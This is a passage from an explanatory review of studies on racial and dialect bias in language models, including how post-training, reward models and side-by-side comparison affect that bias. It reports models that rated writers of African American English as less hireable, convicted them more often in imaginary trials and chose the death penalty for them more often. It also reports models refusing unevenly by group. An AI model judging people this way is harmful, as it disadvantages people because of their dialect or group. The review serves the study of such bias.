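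However, the formula may have learned to detect informal spelling. One of the messages that a model wrote for a caring but unintelligent user contained "computors" and "i dont no alot". If the models associate misspelling with low intelligence, a formula trained on such messages would give low scores to any text with unusual spelling. Still, lower competence scores went with more hedging in the reply, and lower scores on either dimension went with replies that another model rated as worse.

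### Comparing two writers

Employers usually compare applicants instead of judging each one alone. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comparison changes language models' dialect bias. The study used the same 2,019 pairs of tweets as Hofmann and colleagues and had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini rate them from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The models saw each tweet either alone or next to its translation.

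The researchers reported Cohen's *d*, which here is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. When the tweets appeared alone, the standard version received better ratings on nearly every trait, but many of the effects were small. For "articulate", *d* was between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models, while for "determined" it was below 0.2.

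Showing a model the tweets together generally made the differences larger. For DeepSeek-V3, effect sizes rose by about 52% on average. One reason could be that the standard version makes the other look less correct. Presenting the two together may also imply that they ought to differ. However, comparison didn't consistently increase the bias in other versions of Llama.

These results also suggest that Törnberg's figures for dialect may be too high for cases where a model reads one text at a time. In Törnberg's experiment, the models received texts in batches of ten, usually with both dialects in the same batch, so they could compare the two.

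Kondapally and colleagues also found that stating a tweet's dialect often increased the bias when the tweets appeared together. They present this as contradicting Hofmann and colleagues, who found more negative stereotypes when race was left unstated. But Hofmann and colleagues' overt questions named a racial group and included no text in the dialect, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet that was already in the prompt. The findings need not conflict, because a model can describe African Americans favourably in general and still rate a sentence labelled as African American English unfavourably.

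### Why minority names did better on hireability

Törnberg's results favour minorities in one respect. All 19 models were more likely to call a person hireable if the person had an Arab name (by 7.6 points on average) or a Black name (3.1 points). Asian names had an advantage in 17 models, but Hispanic names made almost no difference. By contrast, studies in which researchers send employers matched applications have found that minority names get fewer replies.

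Törnberg suggests that post-training caused this by overcorrecting. Comparing a Lakisha with an Emily is an easy, well-known test of discrimination, so developers have a strong reason to make sure models pass it. They have less reason to check whether a model calls Lakisha undisciplined. The dialect result fits this explanation, because every model rated writers of African American Language as less hireable, by 30.5 points on average.

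The explanation is plausible but untested. Testing it would require comparing base models with the assistants developers made from them. It also doesn't explain why developers would have corrected the models for Arab names but not for Hispanic ones.

### Before and after post-training

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, a successor that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

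| What the prompt contained | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A mention of African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| A text in African American Language | −1.15 | −1.03 |

Human feedback seems to have made the overt stereotypes more flattering and left the covert ones almost unchanged. OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, so Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the post-training themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B with three common methods and Mistral 7B with one of them, using published examples of preferred and rejected answers. Associations with explicit racial labels shifted, but associations with dialect kept much the same pattern.

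Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American Language, and neutral ones with standard English. Hofmann and colleagues had found a different pattern. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3, which had received far more post-training, showed less of this split between extreme and neutral traits, but associated most traits of every kind with standard English.

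These experiments show that ordinary post-training does little to change judgments based on dialect, as one would expect if the training examples never deal with it. Kondapally and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, training Llama 3.1 8B to give each tweet in African American Language the rating it had given the standard version. This reduced the differences in ratings for only about half of the traits, and when the tweets appeared together, the difference in intelligence ratings grew.

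Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training can increase bias. They asked the base and assistant versions of Llama 3 70B whether they agreed with statements linking "black" to bad traits, guilt or weapons. Post-training reduced agreement from 50% to 8%. They then had the models match the words "black" and "white" with items such as "revolver" and "wallet". On this task, post-training raised the share of answers linking "black" to the negative item from 64% to 91%, where 50% would mean no preference.

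The second result may have little to do with people. When Sun and colleagues specified that the words meant colours, the assistant's score was almost the same, at 94%. English speakers talk of black moods and black marks, so a model could match "black" with guilt without any link to race. When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score fell to 38.5%, which slightly favours the Black names. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that post-training changes answers to prompts clearly about race than that it worsens hidden racism.

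Sun and colleagues supported this interpretation by replacing a smaller model's internal calculations for "black" and "white" with ones from a prompt about race, which reduced the bias from 97% to 71%. Associating the words with race seems to have triggered a correction that did not occur when their meaning was ambiguous.

*Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases* examines a more general bias, preference for one's own group. The researchers had 77 models write sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are" and used software to classify each sentence's tone. For the 56 models that could simply continue the sentence, the odds of a positive tone were 93% higher after "We are", and the odds of a negative tone were 115% higher after "They are". In human-written web text, the figures were 68% and 70%.

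Models trained on human preferences showed less of both tendencies than their base models did. But most of them needed a different prompt that included some web text as context, which may explain part of the difference. "They" also doesn't refer to a subordinate group, so the study can't show whether post-training weakens stereotypes of one. Its experiment with partisan tweets is more informative because it shows that selecting the training text can prevent a model from learning a bias. GPT-2 didn't become more biased when the researchers first removed the positive sentences about "we" and the negative ones about "they".

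### What post-training rewards

Post-training could also add bias. People can't rate every answer, so developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, then adjust the assistant towards answers that score well. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on questions with a stereotyped answer and an alternative. On the StereoSet benchmark, two more often scored the stereotyped answer higher, while others showed no clear preference. Describing the person whose views the reward model should represent didn't reliably help.

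*Rejected Dialects* (2025) documents a bias against African American Language in reward models. An assistant trained with such a model would learn to favor standard English, whatever the developers intended. Elle gathered most of the data in 2024, and leading companies don't publish their reward models, so the effect on current assistants is unknown.

Refusals can be one-sided as well. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, had seven models fill in blanks with the name of a group. On race, the models refused 13.6% of the time when the missing group was described negatively and 3.4% when it was described positively. On Indian caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. A model that won't call a low-caste person polluted but will call a Brahmin pure still ranks the two castes in the traditional order. However, one of the sentences was about who "was considered pure and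 sacred", and "Brahmin" is a historically accurate answer. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company with a commercial interest in finding such faults.

These studies suggest that post-training mostly changes answers to questions that are recognisably about race. The evidence is strongest for dialect, where three groups of researchers found negative associations in models that had already been post-trained. It is weaker for names, because the remaining gaps are small and no one has compared them before and after post-training.

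### Trait scores and decisions

A gap of one or two points in a label such as "aggressive" might never affect anyone unless the label directly determines a decision or a finding. For example, a website may hide a post because a model called it toxic, or a researcher may use a model's labels to report that one group's posts are angrier. Törnberg points out that checking a small sample of the labels against human ones is unlikely to reveal such a bias.

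As with the Chinese regions, trait scores are a poor guide to hiring. The models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined but more hireable, so an employer who asked for an overall verdict would favour them, while one who ranked applicants by self-discipline would put them at a disadvantage. Hofmann and colleagues tested decisions directly and found that models matched writers of African American Language with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of those who used standard English. When the crime was murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 22.8% of those who used standard English.

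In those trials, the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, which no court would accept. Törnberg's introductions contain little more information. Someone who knows only that a person likes quiet evenings can judge by little except the name, and people, too, rely more on stereotypes when they know nothing else. A more realistic test would gradually add a work history and references and measure whether the gaps shrink. If they didn't, the models would be failing to individuate, which is a more serious fault than guessing badly about a stranger.
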